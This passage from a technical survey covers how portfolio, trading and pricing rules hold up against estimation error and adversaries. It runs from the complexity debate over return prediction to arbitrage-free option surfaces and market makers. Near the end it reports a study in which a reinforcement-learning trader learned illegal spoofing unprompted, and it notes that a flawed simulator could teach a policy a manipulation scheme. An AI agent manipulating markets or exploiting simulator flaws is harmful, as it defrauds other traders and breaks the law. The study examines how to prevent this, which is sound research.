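Jagannathan and Ma found that once they banned short sales, a plain covariance matrix of monthly returns worked as well as more elaborate estimates, including ones based on shrinkage or daily data. The ban had already removed much of the error that those methods are meant to reduce.

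A limit on total exposure is less strict. It requires

|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_N| ≤ c,

where the weights sum to 1. Setting c = 1 bans short sales, and a larger c allows some. If no estimated covariance is wrong by more than e, the estimated variance of the portfolio is wrong by at most c²e. The 635% and −535% portfolio has an exposure of 11.7, so this bound is 137 times as large as under a ban. A fund with 130% in long positions and 30% in short ones has an exposure of 1.6, which raises the bound only to 2.6 times as large.

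The error in the portfolio's expected return is at most c times the largest error for any asset. Under a ban, an optimizer can still put everything in the asset whose return is most overestimated. In the two-asset example with equal true returns, this would do little harm because the assets are almost the same. On Gelmini and Uberti's industry data, mean-variance optimization with a ban had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.14, against 0.22 for equal weighting.

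Another option is to limit the number of assets. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) notes that more assets can only help in theory, but that each one adds parameters the investor has to estimate. The book chapter *Constraints*, by contrast, argues that constraints make portfolios less efficient and that investors can address the concerns behind them in better ways. In the covariance example, a ban does make the portfolio worse if the estimates are accurate, so the disagreement depends largely on how much an investor should trust the estimates.

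### Weights as a function of firm characteristics

An investor can also choose a formula that turns facts about each firm into a portfolio weight. Brandt, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2009), in *Parametric Portfolio Policies*, do this for all stocks in a large US database. With three characteristics, the rule is

wᵢ = bᵢ + (θ₁ · sizeᵢ + θ₂ · valueᵢ + θ₃ · momentumᵢ)/N.

Here bᵢ is the stock's weight in a benchmark such as the whole market. Value compares a firm's accounting worth with its market price, and momentum is the stock's recent return. The method rescales each characteristic across stocks to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the adjustments sum to 0 and the weights still sum to 1. Training chooses θ to maximize the average utility of past portfolio returns, a score that rises with return and falls with risk.

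For 1,000 stocks, mean-variance optimization needs 1,000 expected returns and 500,500 variances and covariances, while the parametric rule needs three numbers. Brandt and colleagues say that the traditional approach gives notoriously noisy and unstable results when there are many assets, because it models all the returns before choosing a portfolio. Their rule skips that step and is easy to extend to trading costs.

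A portfolio rule with few parameters can still produce large positions. Suppose the benchmark gives each of the 1,000 stocks 0.1%, θ₂ = 2, and the other coefficients are zero. A stock one standard deviation above average on value gets 0.3%, and a stock one standard deviation below average gets −0.1%. Doubling θ₂ would double every deviation from the benchmark. An investor who wants to limit exposure still needs a separate rule or penalty.

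Researchers already knew from the same market's history that size, value and momentum had been profitable, so the number of fitted parameters understates how much searching went into the rule. The same is true of trading strategies chosen after many unreported tests.

*Deep Parametric Portfolio Policies* replaces the linear formula with a neural network, which can learn, for example, that momentum matters more for small firms than for large ones. The network has many more parameters, but it still applies the same function to every stock, so it cannot give a firm a special weight just because that firm happened to do well in the training data. The network can still fit chance patterns in the characteristics.

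### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) makes the strongest case against small models. It proves, under its assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are compared with models that have more parameters than observations. In its empirical test, a model forecasts the next month's return on the US stock market, and the size of the investment depends on the forecast.

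The model starts with 15 variables, such as the ratio of dividends to prices and the previous month's return. It turns them into up to 12,000 random sine and cosine features, similar to those in the walking-robot policies. Training fits one coefficient per feature, in some tests to just 12 months of returns. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit those months perfectly, and the method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

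Adding features generally improved performance on new months. The working-paper version of *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* attributes much of the gain to the models' ability to predict recessions. If so, restricting a model to a few parameters would have discarded real information.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy performed well but disputes that it learned to do so. With more features than observations, the forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training window:

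forecast = w₁ · (last month's return) + … + w₁₂ · (return 12 months ago).

The weights depend only on the predictor variables, not on the returns. With thousands of random features, the similarity between the current month and an earlier one is approximately

exp(−2d²),

where d is the distance between the two months' values of the 15 variables. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. Months that resemble the present generally get more weight.

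Most of the variables change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The strategy therefore invests more after recent gains, which makes it a momentum strategy. When the variables are volatile, even recent months look different from the present, and the weights shrink. Nagel argues that this explains why the strategy reduced its investments before recessions.

He then built a much simpler rule. Its weights decline linearly from the latest month to the twelfth, and it divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. Its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the model with 12,000 features. This ratio is the average return that market exposure does not explain, divided by the remaining risk. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

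Nagel also changed the data to test what the large model had learned. In one version, he added a component to returns that made gains tend to reverse, so that momentum would lose money. In another, he randomly flipped the signs of changes in the predictors, which destroyed much of the information in them but preserved their persistence and volatility. The last column shows what remained after he accounted for the simple momentum rule:

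| Data | Information ratio of the large model (t-statistic) | After accounting for momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.10 (0.9) |
| Returns that reverse | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.07 (−0.6) |
| Scrambled predictors | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.09 (0.8) |

The model kept following momentum when momentum lost money, which suggests that it had not learned from the returns. The loss falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the algebra supports the same conclusion because the weights do not depend on the returns. Scrambling the predictors barely reduced performance, although it could not remove all their information, because their volatility might itself help predict returns.

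Nagel also calculated the most that such a model could learn from 12 months. If returns depended on 12,000 predictors and the investor observed all of them, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.02 at the noise level Kelly and colleagues assumed. Even with no noise, it would be about 0.10, compared with roughly 0.30 in the data. Nagel assumed that the predictive information was spread evenly over uncorrelated predictors. If a few combinations of predictors contained most of this information, 12 months could reveal more.

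### The reply and the meaning of parameter counts

Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, its number of parameters, from its effective complexity, and discuss how the fitting method restrains a large model. They also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones. Nagel objects that those predictors had constant volatility, so the test removed the volatility timing the strategy relied on. His own test used scrambled predictors that preserved this timing.

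Researchers also disagree about how to average over the random features. Nagel recounts that the advantage of larger models disappeared when Buncic averaged the forecasts from many random draws before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud answered that an average of many small models is itself a complex model.

Researchers also disagree about where the gains end. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) interprets the original results as showing no benefit beyond about 50 features per observation, so it uses 600 features for 12 months. Nagel interprets them as showing that the best results need between 100 and 1,000 features per observation.

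*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on how predictable returns truly are, allowing for what a model cannot learn from a limited sample. Returns could be more predictable than any fitted model shows, but an investor could not profit from that predictability without enough data to find it.

Kelly and colleagues measured whether larger models performed better on new data, while Nagel tested whether that performance came from patterns in the training returns. Both findings can be true, because adding features improved the strategy mainly by bringing it closer to a fixed momentum rule that suited the period. Nagel still expects large models to do better than arbitrarily small ones if they have suitable regularization and enough data. He also considers learning more plausible in models of many individual stocks, which had higher Sharpe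 ratios when trained on 360 months of data than on 12.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much a policy can exploit chance patterns. The large model's forecast combines only 12 past returns, however many features the model has, and the weights do not depend on those returns. If no recent month resembles the present, the similarities are close to zero, and in the basic version of the method the forecast is too. Mean-variance optimization of two assets has far fewer parameters but can produce a position of 635%.

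Adding parameters can raise or lower the risk. For 12 observations at the same noise level as before, Nagel's formula gives a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.04 with 14 predictors, 0.08 with 24 and 0.005 with 12,000. A perfect fit often requires large coefficients when there are only slightly more predictors than observations, and large coefficients magnify noise. With thousands of predictors, the coefficients stay small, but 12 observations contain little information about so many predictors.

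## Trading and pricing rules whose form carries a guarantee

Most of the portfolio rules in the previous section depend on estimates from past returns, but some other rules in finance have guarantees that need no estimates. Some trading rules have a positive expected gain whether prices tend to rise or fall, and some pricing rules ensure that no combination of trades earns a riskless profit. These guarantees are narrow, and none of them protects against a counterparty with better information than the rule uses.

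### A long account and a short account

Suppose a trader splits capital V₀ equally between two accounts. The long account always invests a fraction w of its value in an asset, and the short account always shorts the same asset by the same fraction of its own value. If the asset returns X in one period, the long account's value is multiplied by 1 + wX and the short account's by 1 − wX. Neither account can fall below zero if w is at most 1 and the asset never returns more than 1/w in a period.

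If returns are independent and each has mean μ, the expected value of each account after N periods is a product of N equal factors. The expected gain is therefore

V₀/2 · [ (1 + wμ)^N + (1 − wμ)^N − 2 ].

When the two powers are multiplied out, the terms with odd powers of μ cancel. What remains is

V₀ · [ N(N − 1)/2 · w²μ² + terms in μ⁴, μ⁶, … ],

which is positive for any nonzero μ and any N above 1. Deshpande and Barmish (2018), in *A Generalization of the Robust Positive Expectation Theorem for Stock Trading*, derive this result for the simultaneous long-short controller, in which each side starts with a fixed investment and adds K times its gains so far. Hsieh (2022), in *On Robustness of Double Linear Trading with Transaction Costs*, uses the two-account form, called the double linear policy, and shows that the two are equivalent when the accounts start out equal.

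The guaranteed gain is small because it depends on the square of μ. With w = 1, an expected return of 0.05% a day and 250 trading days, the expected gain is about 0.8%, while holding the asset is expected to earn about 13%. If the expected return is −0.05% a day, the policy's expected gain is the same, while holding the asset is expected to lose 12%. The trader gives up most of the return from a rising price in exchange for not having to predict the price's direction.

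The policy follows trends. Its net position is w times the difference between the two accounts, which starts at zero. When the price rises, the long account grows and the short account shrinks, so the net position becomes positive. When the price falls, the reverse happens. Because the policy trades in response to public price changes, other traders may be able to anticipate its trades.

### Frequent small losses and occasional large gains

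A positive expected gain does not mean that the policy usually makes money. O'Brien, Burke and Burke (2018), in *A Generalized Framework for Simultaneous Long-Short Feedback Trading*, show that if the price moves smoothly and the trader adjusts continuously, the policy profits whenever the final price differs from the starting price. Real prices fluctuate, and a trend follower loses money on fluctuations. If a price rises from 100 to 110 and returns to 100, the long account with w = 1 breaks even, but the short account ends with 0.9 × 1.091 = 0.982 of its starting value.

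Suppose the asset in the example has a volatility of 20% a year and follows a standard random-walk model. If the price ends the year at q times its starting level, the capital ends at about

V₀/2 · (q + 0.96/q).

This is more than V₀ only if the price has risen or fallen by more than about 20%. With an expected return of 0.05% a day, the chance of that is about 40%, so the policy loses money in most years. It never loses more than about 2% in this model, and its gains have no upper limit. The standard deviation of the gain is 3.8%, nearly five times the expected gain.

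O'Brien and colleagues found the same skewness when they tested the policy on 495 stocks in the S&P 500 during 2017. They also tested a generalized version that lets the short side have a different starting size and a different K. They chose its parameters separately for each stock, using data from 2016, to bring the gain close to a target of 15% with little variation. The table gives gains as a percentage of the initial long investment:

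| Policy | First quartile | Median | Mean | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sides, K = 1 | −2.9% | about 0% | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| Equal sides, K = 5 | −13.1% | −2.0% | 13.8% | 23.7% |
| Tuned for each stock | 0.4% | 15.5% | 16.1% | 29.3% |

With K = 5, the mean gain was large but the median stock lost money. Tuning raised the median to 15.5% but removed the guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds when the two sides have different values of K, but not when they have different starting sizes. A trader who starts with a larger long side is betting that the price will rise, and most of these stocks did rise in 2017. The sample also includes only companies still in the index after the test, which tends to leave out those that did badly.

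### Transaction costs

The expected gain shrinks with the square of the trend, while trading costs do not, so any cost defeats the guarantee when the trend is weak enough. Hsieh models a cost of c times the whole position in every period, which changes the expected gain to

V₀/2 · [ (1 + w(μ − c))^N + (1 − w(μ + c))^N − 2 ].

In the example, a cost of 0.01% a day turns the expected gain of 0.8% into an expected loss of 1.7%. To break even, the trader would need an asset whose price is expected to rise by about 25% a year or fall by about 20%. Hsieh also gives a simple condition that guarantees a positive expected gain, but it is much stricter than necessary. In this example, it requires an expected return of at least 0.29% a day, enough to double the price within a year.

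This model resembles a daily fee for holding a position more than a commission on trades. With w = 1, the long account never needs to trade after it opens, and the short account trades about 2% of its value on a typical day. A commission of 0.01% on those trades would cost about 0.03% of the capital a year. The policy would keep most of its expected gain in the example, but it would lose money on average on an asset with a trend of 2% a year, where the expected gain before costs is 0.02%.

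### Returns that depend on each other

Over two periods, the gain is exactly

V₀ · w² · X₁ · X₂,

so the policy profits when the price moves in the same direction twice and loses when it reverses. If the returns are independent, the average of X₁X₂ is μ². If rises tend to precede falls, it can be negative. For an asset with 20% volatility and an expected return of 5% a year, a correlation of about −0.03 between successive days' returns is enough to make the expected gain over a year negative.

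Hsieh and Wang (2023), in *Robust Trading in a Generalized Lattice Market*, study returns that depend on earlier returns and on other assets. They obtain only an "approximate" guarantee, which may fail when rises and falls are equally large and common. In their test on 30 large US companies from January to July 2023, nine versions of the strategy with equal long and short accounts gained between 0.2% and 6.8%, including a 0.01% trading cost and interest on uninvested cash. Versions that put 70% or 90% of the capital in the short accounts lost money because the market was rising.

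The guarantee can also fail if the trader changes w in response to returns. *On Robustness of Double Linear Policy with Time-Varying Weights* (Wang and Hsieh, 2023) extends the guarantee to fractions that vary over time. The main term in the expected gain is then V₀μ² times the sum of the products of all pairs of fractions, which is positive if at least two fractions are positive. The paper allows fractions that depend on past returns, but its proof treats them as fixed in advance. Suppose an asset returns 2% or −1% with equal probability, and a trader uses w = 1 in the first period, then w = 1 in the second after a loss and w = 0 after a gain. The expected return is 0.5% in each period, but the expected gain is negative, at ½ × (−1%) × 0.5% of V₀.

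Trading two different stocks, long in one and short in the other, adds another source of error, because the trader may know only roughly how their expected returns relate. Deshpande and Barmish prove conditions under which the guarantee still holds. If the uncertainty is too large, no value of K provides the guarantee. Suppose the trader in the earlier example assumes that both stocks have the same expected return. If the expected return of the stock on the short side is 10% higher than the other's, the expected gain falls from 0.8% to 0.2%. If it is 20% higher, the trade has an expected loss of 0.3%.

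### Planning the fraction to invest

Tan and Hsieh (2026), in *Dynamic Weight Optimization for Double Linear Policy*, choose w each day with a predictive controller that weighs expected wealth against its variance. They tested it on daily prices from 2020 to 2025. Each cell gives the total return, the annual Sharpe ratio and the largest fall from a peak, before costs:

| Asset | Holding the asset | Constant w | Planned w |
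|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 1,129% / 1.00 / 77% | 140% / 0.85 / 42% | 145% / 1.39 / 18% |
| Tesla | 1,529% / 1.03 / 74% | 156% / 0.94 / 37% | 194% / 1.42 / 12% |
| Ethereum | 2,193% / 1.05 / 79% | 328% / 0.84 / 52% | 250% / 1.70 / 10% |
| Apple | 285% / 0.87 / 33% | 82% / 0.66 / 26% | 92% / 1.04 / 13% |

The constant policy had a lower Sharpe ratio than holding each asset. All four prices rose greatly over the period, so the test does not show how useful the short account would be in a long decline.

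The planned policy did better, but its guarantee is weaker. The controller requires a non-negative predicted gain, which it calculates from an average of recent returns. Over one step, the expected gain is wμ times the difference between the long and short accounts, so the requirement protects the trader only if the estimate of μ has the right sign. The original policy needed no such estimate. Even with a correct estimate, the strict guarantee holds only when the controller plans one day ahead, and in the Bitcoin test it planned 29 days ahead. The cost model also includes the cost of changing w but not of the trades needed to keep w constant, so it understates the costs of both policies.

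### Arbitrage between option prices

A pricing rule can ensure that no combination of its own prices offers a riskless profit, which is a stronger guarantee than a positive average profit. The standard example is a set of option prices. A call option gives its owner the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on a future date. Dealers quote options at many strikes and dates, and usually express each price as an implied volatility, the volatility that would produce that price in the Black-Scholes formula. These volatilities form a surface over strikes and dates.

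A static arbitrage is a set of trades made at today's prices that can make money later and cannot lose any. Suppose a dealer quotes calls with the same date as follows:

| Strike | $90 | $100 | $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $13 | $9 | $4 |

A counterparty can buy the first and third and sell two of the second, which brings in $1 immediately. This position, called a butterfly, pays nothing if the asset ends below $90 or above $110, and up to $10 in between. Ruling out this arbitrage requires call prices to be a convex function of the strike, so that the middle price is never above the average of its neighbors. The curvature also gives the probabilities that the prices imply for the asset's future value, so a butterfly arbitrage corresponds to a negative probability.

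A calendar arbitrage uses options with two different expiry dates. Without interest or dividends, a call should cost at least as much as one with the same strike and an earlier expiry. Otherwise, a counterparty can buy the later call and sell the earlier one for a profit, because when the earlier call expires, the later one is worth at least what the earlier one pays out.

### Parameter conditions for an arbitrage-free surface

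Many dealers fit option prices with a formula called SVI, for "stochastic volatility inspired". For each date, it sets the total variance, which is the squared implied volatility times the time remaining, to

ω(k) = a + b · [ ρ(k − m) + √( (k − m)² + σ² ) ],

where k is the logarithm of the strike divided by the forward price (the price agreed today for delivery on that date). The formula has five parameters, and some settings allow arbitrage. Gatheral and Jacquier (2012), in *Arbitrage-free SVI volatility surfaces*, give an example by Axel Vogt with a = −0.0410, b = 0.1331, m = 0.3586, ρ = 0.3060 and σ = 0.4153. At a strike about 2.7 times the forward price, this smooth and ordinary-looking curve implies a negative probability. Calls with that strike are worth less than 0.01% of the forward price, so a counterparty could gain very little from this particular error.

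Gatheral and Jacquier then define a smaller family, called SSVI, that covers all dates together:

ω(k, θ) = θ/2 · [ 1 + ρφ(θ)k + √( (φ(θ)k + ρ)² + 1 − ρ² ) ].

Here θ is the total variance for a strike equal to the forward price, ρ controls how lopsided the curve is, and φ is a positive function that controls how steep it is. The surface has no static arbitrage if

1. θ never falls as the date moves further away;
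2. the derivative of θφ(θ) lies between 0 and φ(θ) · (1 + √(1 − ρ²))/ρ²;
3. θφ(θ)(1 + |ρ|) < 4;
4. θφ(θ)²(1 + |ρ|) ≤ 4.

The conditions on θ and on the derivative are necessary and sufficient to exclude calendar arbitrage. The two upper limits of 4 are sufficient to exclude butterfly arbitrage, and the first is close to necessary.

A designer can build all four conditions into the formula, for example by choosing φ(θ) = η/√(θ(1 + θ)). The only remaining requirements are that θ must not fall with time and that η(1 + |ρ|) must be at most 2. If ρ is −0.7, any positive η up to about 1.18 is safe. A surface fitted to noisy quotes within these limits may fit poorly, but it will not contain static arbitrage.

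SSVI excludes some safe surfaces as well as unsafe ones. It seemed impossible to Gatheral and Jacquier to find general conditions on the five original SVI parameters that would exclude butterfly arbitrage. *No arbitrage SVI* (2020) later found the complete set of safe parameters for a single expiry date, so a dealer can keep the more flexible formula.

### Neural surfaces with penalties and with built-in structure

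Neural networks can fit option prices more closely than these formulas. *Volatility Surface Reconstruction Using Deep Learning Under No-Arbitrage Constraints* (Rodriguez Manzi, 2026) compared six kinds of network with SVI at filling in missing volatilities. For options on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the networks' errors were about half as large as SVI's. However, networks trained without constraints can produce surfaces that allow arbitrage.

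Penalizing arbitrage made the networks' surfaces fail a butterfly test less often. On simulated data, the penalty also made three of the six networks more accurate, but on real data it made every network less accurate. The test is imperfect because it checks whether implied variance is convex, while the exact condition concerns call prices. The original simulated surfaces failed the test at about 8.6% of points, although they came from a model without arbitrage.

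Penalties leave some violations because training checks for them only at selected points and weighs them against accuracy. *Deep Smoothing of the Implied Volatility Surface* (2019) multiplies an SSVI surface by a network's output and uses penalties to discourage arbitrage. *Beyond Surrogate Modeling* (2022) acknowledges that such penalties do not fully prevent arbitrage. In *Forecasting implied volatility surface with generative diffusion models* (2025), a penalty lowered every reported measure of arbitrage in the generated surfaces without reducing forecast accuracy, but no measure reached zero.

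*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) compares three training methods on 251 daily surfaces for Nasdaq-100 options. One method learns slack variables along with the surface. These are non-negative numbers that measure the margin by which the surface satisfies each condition. This method was the only one that removed all violations, and it also fitted the data best. The result covers only the surfaces tested and does not prove that every surface the network could produce would satisfy the conditions.

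Built-in structure can provide such a proof but sometimes makes a network less flexible, which is why *Deep Local Volatility* (2020) tried penalties. *Arbitrage-Free Implied Volatility Surface Reconstruction via Additive Martingales* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss of flexibility by having the network describe how the asset's price might change instead of predicting volatilities directly. The network takes nine option quotes and produces a probability distribution of price changes for each of 30 intervals over two years. A fixed calculation combines these distributions and computes each call price as an average payout.

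This excludes both butterfly and calendar arbitrage whatever the network's weights are. An average of call payouts is a convex function of the strike, so butterfly arbitrage cannot arise. Each later price is an earlier price multiplied by an independent random factor with a mean of 1. The factor spreads the prices out without changing their average, which cannot lower the average payout of a call whose strike is the same fraction of the forward price, so calendar arbitrage cannot arise either.

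On ten sets of real option data, Luo and colleagues found competitive accuracy and no material violations in 2,500 surfaces. Their program represents each distribution on a finite grid, which can introduce small calendar errors, and they derive a limit on the size of those errors. They also say models fitted separately to each surface remain the most accurate in practice.

None of these methods ensures that the prices are right. For example, a surface with 20% volatility at every strike and date has no static arbitrage. If the asset's true volatility is 30%, a one-year call with a strike equal to a forward price of $100 should cost $11.92 (ignoring interest), but the dealer using this surface sells it for $7.97. A counterparty who knows the true volatility can buy the call and lock in most of the difference by trading the asset as its price changes. The guarantee also does not cover differences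 between this dealer's quotes and other dealers' quotes.

### Market makers with a cost function

A market maker offers to trade with anyone at its current prices. In a prediction market, it might sell contracts that pay $1 if a particular outcome occurs. One way to set the prices is to choose a convex function C(q), where q lists how many contracts of each kind the market maker has sold. A trader who changes the total from q to q′ pays

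C(q′) − C(q).

The price of one more contract is the slope of C in that direction. Because C is convex, buying a contract raises its price.

Splitting a trade doesn't change its total cost because the intermediate values of C cancel. Going from q to q″ and then to q′ costs [C(q″) − C(q)] + [C(q′) − C(q″)], the same as going directly. Any sequence of trades that starts and ends at q therefore costs zero in total. If the prices are also non-negative and always sum to $1, every set of contracts costs at least its smallest possible payout, so no trade guarantees a profit.

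Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule is the best-known example. It uses

C(q) = b · ln( e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b) ),

where b controls how slowly prices move. The market maker starts with no contracts sold and C(0) = b · ln n. If outcome i occurs, it pays out qᵢ and has collected C(q) − C(0). Since C(q) is always at least qᵢ, its loss is at most

b · ln n.

Suppose there are two outcomes, Yes and No, and b = $100. Both prices start at $0.50, and the market maker can never lose more than $69.31. A trader who buys 100 Yes contracts pays $62.01, which raises their price to $0.73. Buying 50 at a time costs $28.09 and then $33.92, for the same total. If the outcome is Yes, the market maker pays out $100, for a net loss of $37.99. If it is No, the market maker keeps the $62.01.

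Informed traders can still profit despite the limit on losses. If someone knows that the true chance of Yes is 90%, their best strategy is to buy until the price reaches $0.90. This takes about 220 contracts, costs $160.94 and earns an expected profit of $36.81 at the market maker's expense. In a prediction market, the organizer may accept this loss as payment for the trader's information. Halving b would halve both the expected profit and the maximum loss, but trades made for other reasons would move prices twice as fast.

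### Pools that keep a function constant

Many cryptocurrency exchanges use a similar rule, called a constant-function market maker. A pool holds two assets and accepts any trade that keeps a function of its holdings constant, most commonly the product of the two amounts. The price depends only on the current holdings, so without fees a trader cannot gain by splitting a trade or by trading the pool back to its original holdings.

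Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $200,000, so its price is $2,000 per token. The price on other exchanges then rises to $2,420. A trader can pay $20,000 into the pool and take out 9.09 tokens, which leaves the product of the two holdings unchanged and raises the pool's price to $2,420. Those tokens are worth $22,000 elsewhere, so the trader earns $2,000. The pool's owners now have $440,000 in assets, but would have had $442,000 if they had kept the original holdings.

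If the outside price returns to $2,000, another trader reverses the exchange and earns $1,818. The pool then has its original holdings back, but it sold the tokens for $2,200 each when they were worth $2,420 and bought them back for $2,200 when they were worth $2,000. Making the same two trades at outside prices would have earned the owners $3,818. The traders could profit without forecasting prices because they had a more recent price than the pool's. Fees can make up for these losses if enough people trade with the pool for reasons other than exploiting its outdated price.

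These pools also lack the small fixed loss limit of the logarithmic rule. If one asset becomes worthless, traders exchange it for the other until the pool holds almost nothing of value.

### Price changes that exclude manipulation

The same reasoning applies to models of how trades move market prices. Huberman and Stanzl (2004) studied when a trader could profit on average by buying and then selling the same number of shares, using only the price changes those trades cause. They proved that if each trade's effect on the price is permanent and depends only on the trade's size, not its timing, the effect must be proportional to size to rule out such profits. Any other function allows manipulation with unlimited expected profit and an unlimited Sharpe ratio.

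Suppose instead that a trade of n shares moves the price by √n cents, and that the trader pays or receives the price after the move. Someone who buys 100 shares one at a time raises the price by 100 cents and pays an average of 50.5 cents above the starting price. Selling all 100 together lowers the price by only 10 cents, so each share sells for 90 cents above the starting price. The profit is 39.5 cents per share, or $39.50 in total. If each share always moved the price by one cent, the sale would return the price to its starting level and the trader would lose $50.50.

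Making the price effect proportional to trade size prevents gains from splitting a trade, because the pieces together move the price as far as the whole trade would. If f(n) is the effect of n shares, ruling out these gains requires f(m + n) = f(m) + f(n), and under mild conditions only proportional functions satisfy this. The logarithmic rule and the constant-product pool also prevent these gains, even though a given trade moves their prices by different amounts at different times. Their prices depend only on the total traded so far, so reversing the trades restores the original price.

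Huberman and Stanzl also showed that temporary effects, which disappear after the trade, can take more general forms without allowing manipulation. Manipulation may therefore still be impossible in a market where large orders move the price less than in proportion to their size, if the permanent part of the effect is proportional. If a simulator treats a square-root effect as permanent, a trading policy trained in it can learn the $39.50 scheme and will then fail in a market that does not behave that way.

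An informed trader can still profit when each trade moves the price in proportion to its size. Suppose shares trade at $50, each share bought raises the price by $0.001, and one trader knows that the true value is $51. They can buy 1,000 shares in small pieces until the price reaches $51, for a profit of $500. If each share raised the price by $0.002, the profit would fall to $250, but someone who needed 1,000 shares for other reasons would pay $1,000 more in total than at the starting price, instead of $500 more.

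## Opponents who learn the rule

The informed traders in the previous section profited from information about an asset's value that the pricing rule lacked. Other opponents profit from knowing what a policy will do next. A simple rule may offer them fewer openings, but they can also work it out sooner. An opponent who sees the inputs and outputs of a linear rule with three inputs can solve for all its coefficients after four suitable observations, but would learn far less from four observations of a network with 72,704 weights.

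Exploitability doesn't capture this difference because it is calculated as if the opponent already knows the policy. Opponents might find a small weakness in a simple policy within days but miss a large one in a complicated policy for years. A designer therefore has to consider how soon opponents will learn a rule as well as how much they can gain once they know it.

### Market makers trained against an adversary

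A market maker in a stock market quotes a price to buy at and a slightly higher price to sell at. It earns the difference, called the spread, when both orders trade. Its main risk is inventory, since it loses money if it holds stock when the price falls.

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated market maker against an adversary that gains whatever the market maker loses. The price moves randomly with drift b, and an order at distance δ from the current price trades at the rate

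A · e^(−kδ).

Wider quotes earn more per trade but result in fewer trades. At each of 200 steps, the adversary could set b between −5 and 5, A between 105 and 175, and k between 1.125 and 1.875.

The market maker's policy had a fixed form. It drew the midpoint and width of its quotes from normal distributions, whose means and variances depended on third-degree polynomials in time and inventory. Every policy used this form, so the policies differed only in their training. The table shows how they did in a market with b = 0, A = 140 and k = 1.5:

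| Training | Final wealth (mean ± standard deviation) | Mean ÷ standard deviation | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 5.57 | 1.42 |
| Random markets | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 5.65 | 1.36 |
| Adversary sets A only | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 5.11 | 1.46 |
| Adversary sets drift only | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 9.51 | 1.43 |
| Adversary sets all three | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.44 |
| Fixed market, small inventory penalty | 66.1 ± 7.4 | 8.94 | 1.44 |
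| Fixed market, larger inventory penalty | 63.4 ± 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.60 |

The full adversary cut the standard deviation by 44% and average wealth by only 3%. The policy's form stayed the same, so this gain came from the adversary, and almost all of it came from the adversary's control of the drift. The adversary learned to push the price down when the market maker held stock and up when it was short. Over a full episode, a drift of 5 against an inventory of ten units costs 50, so the market maker learned to keep its inventory near zero.

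A small inventory penalty achieved most of the same improvement without an adversary. A designer who knows the weakness can therefore correct it directly, but an adversary can find weaknesses the designer has overlooked.

Using a polynomial policy also reduced profit only slightly in this market. A market maker that ignores risk does best by quoting 1/k = 0.67 from the current price on each side. About 140/e = 51.5 orders then trade on each side, for a total profit of about 69. The polynomial policy earned 67. Spooner and Savani did not train a large network for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether the polynomial form is harder to exploit.

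### Clustered orders and price impact

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, used a more realistic market, in which each trade makes further trades more likely for a while and can also move the price. They used neural networks instead of polynomials and tested them in 19 markets. Their main measure was average wealth in the worst 10% of runs.

By this measure, an adversary that controlled only b, A and k produced a better policy than random markets did in just 9 of the 19 tests. But this count hides an important difference. The policies trained on random markets ended with an average short position of about 1.5 units, so they gained when the price fell. The table gives the worst-10% average in three markets that differ only in drift:

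| Training | Price drifts down | No drift | Price drifts up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 9.0 | 3.9 | −1.6 |
| Random markets | 15.2 | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| Adversary sets b, A and k | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| New method | 14.2 | 14.6 | 15.2 |

An opponent who could choose the drift would push the price up to hurt the short position. Against that opponent, the policy trained with the older adversary does twice as well as the one trained on random markets, but it does worse in the other two columns.

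The new method beat the older adversarial training in all 19 markets and random training in 18. Yang and Xu added a memory to the policy and extended the adversary's control to clustering and price impact. They did not test either change alone, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with robustness. In the plain market, the new policy earned 27.0 on average, while a policy trained only in that market earned 15.0. The second policy should have been hard to beat there, so its training probably stopped well short of the best policy. Spooner and Savani's polynomial policies earned about 67 with the same nominal settings, so unless the two simulators differ in some important way, all of the networks were far from the best policy.

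In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a trader against an adversary that shifts economic conditions in a learned market simulator. They report higher profits and lower risk than nine other methods, but they also added a new simulator and a network that infers hidden market conditions. Again, the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the adversary.

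### Removing the actions that spoofing needs

A learned policy can also exploit others, for example by spoofing. Spoofing, which is illegal in the United States, means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade, often to create a false impression of demand. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a trader to maximize profit in a simulated stock market with about a thousand other traders. Ten of these predicted prices from the orders waiting to trade, which made them vulnerable to spoofing.

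A restricted version of the trader could only buy immediately, sell its shares or do nothing. It had no waiting orders to cancel, so it could not have learned to spoof. An unrestricted version could also place, cancel and replace waiting orders. It learned to spoof, although nothing in its reward referred to spoofing.

Two more versions had the full set of actions and a detector that scored the trader's last 20 order actions for signs of spoofing. In one, a high score reduced the reward. In the other, it made the suspicious action less likely. The last column covers nine of the ten vulnerable traders and leaves out the fastest one:

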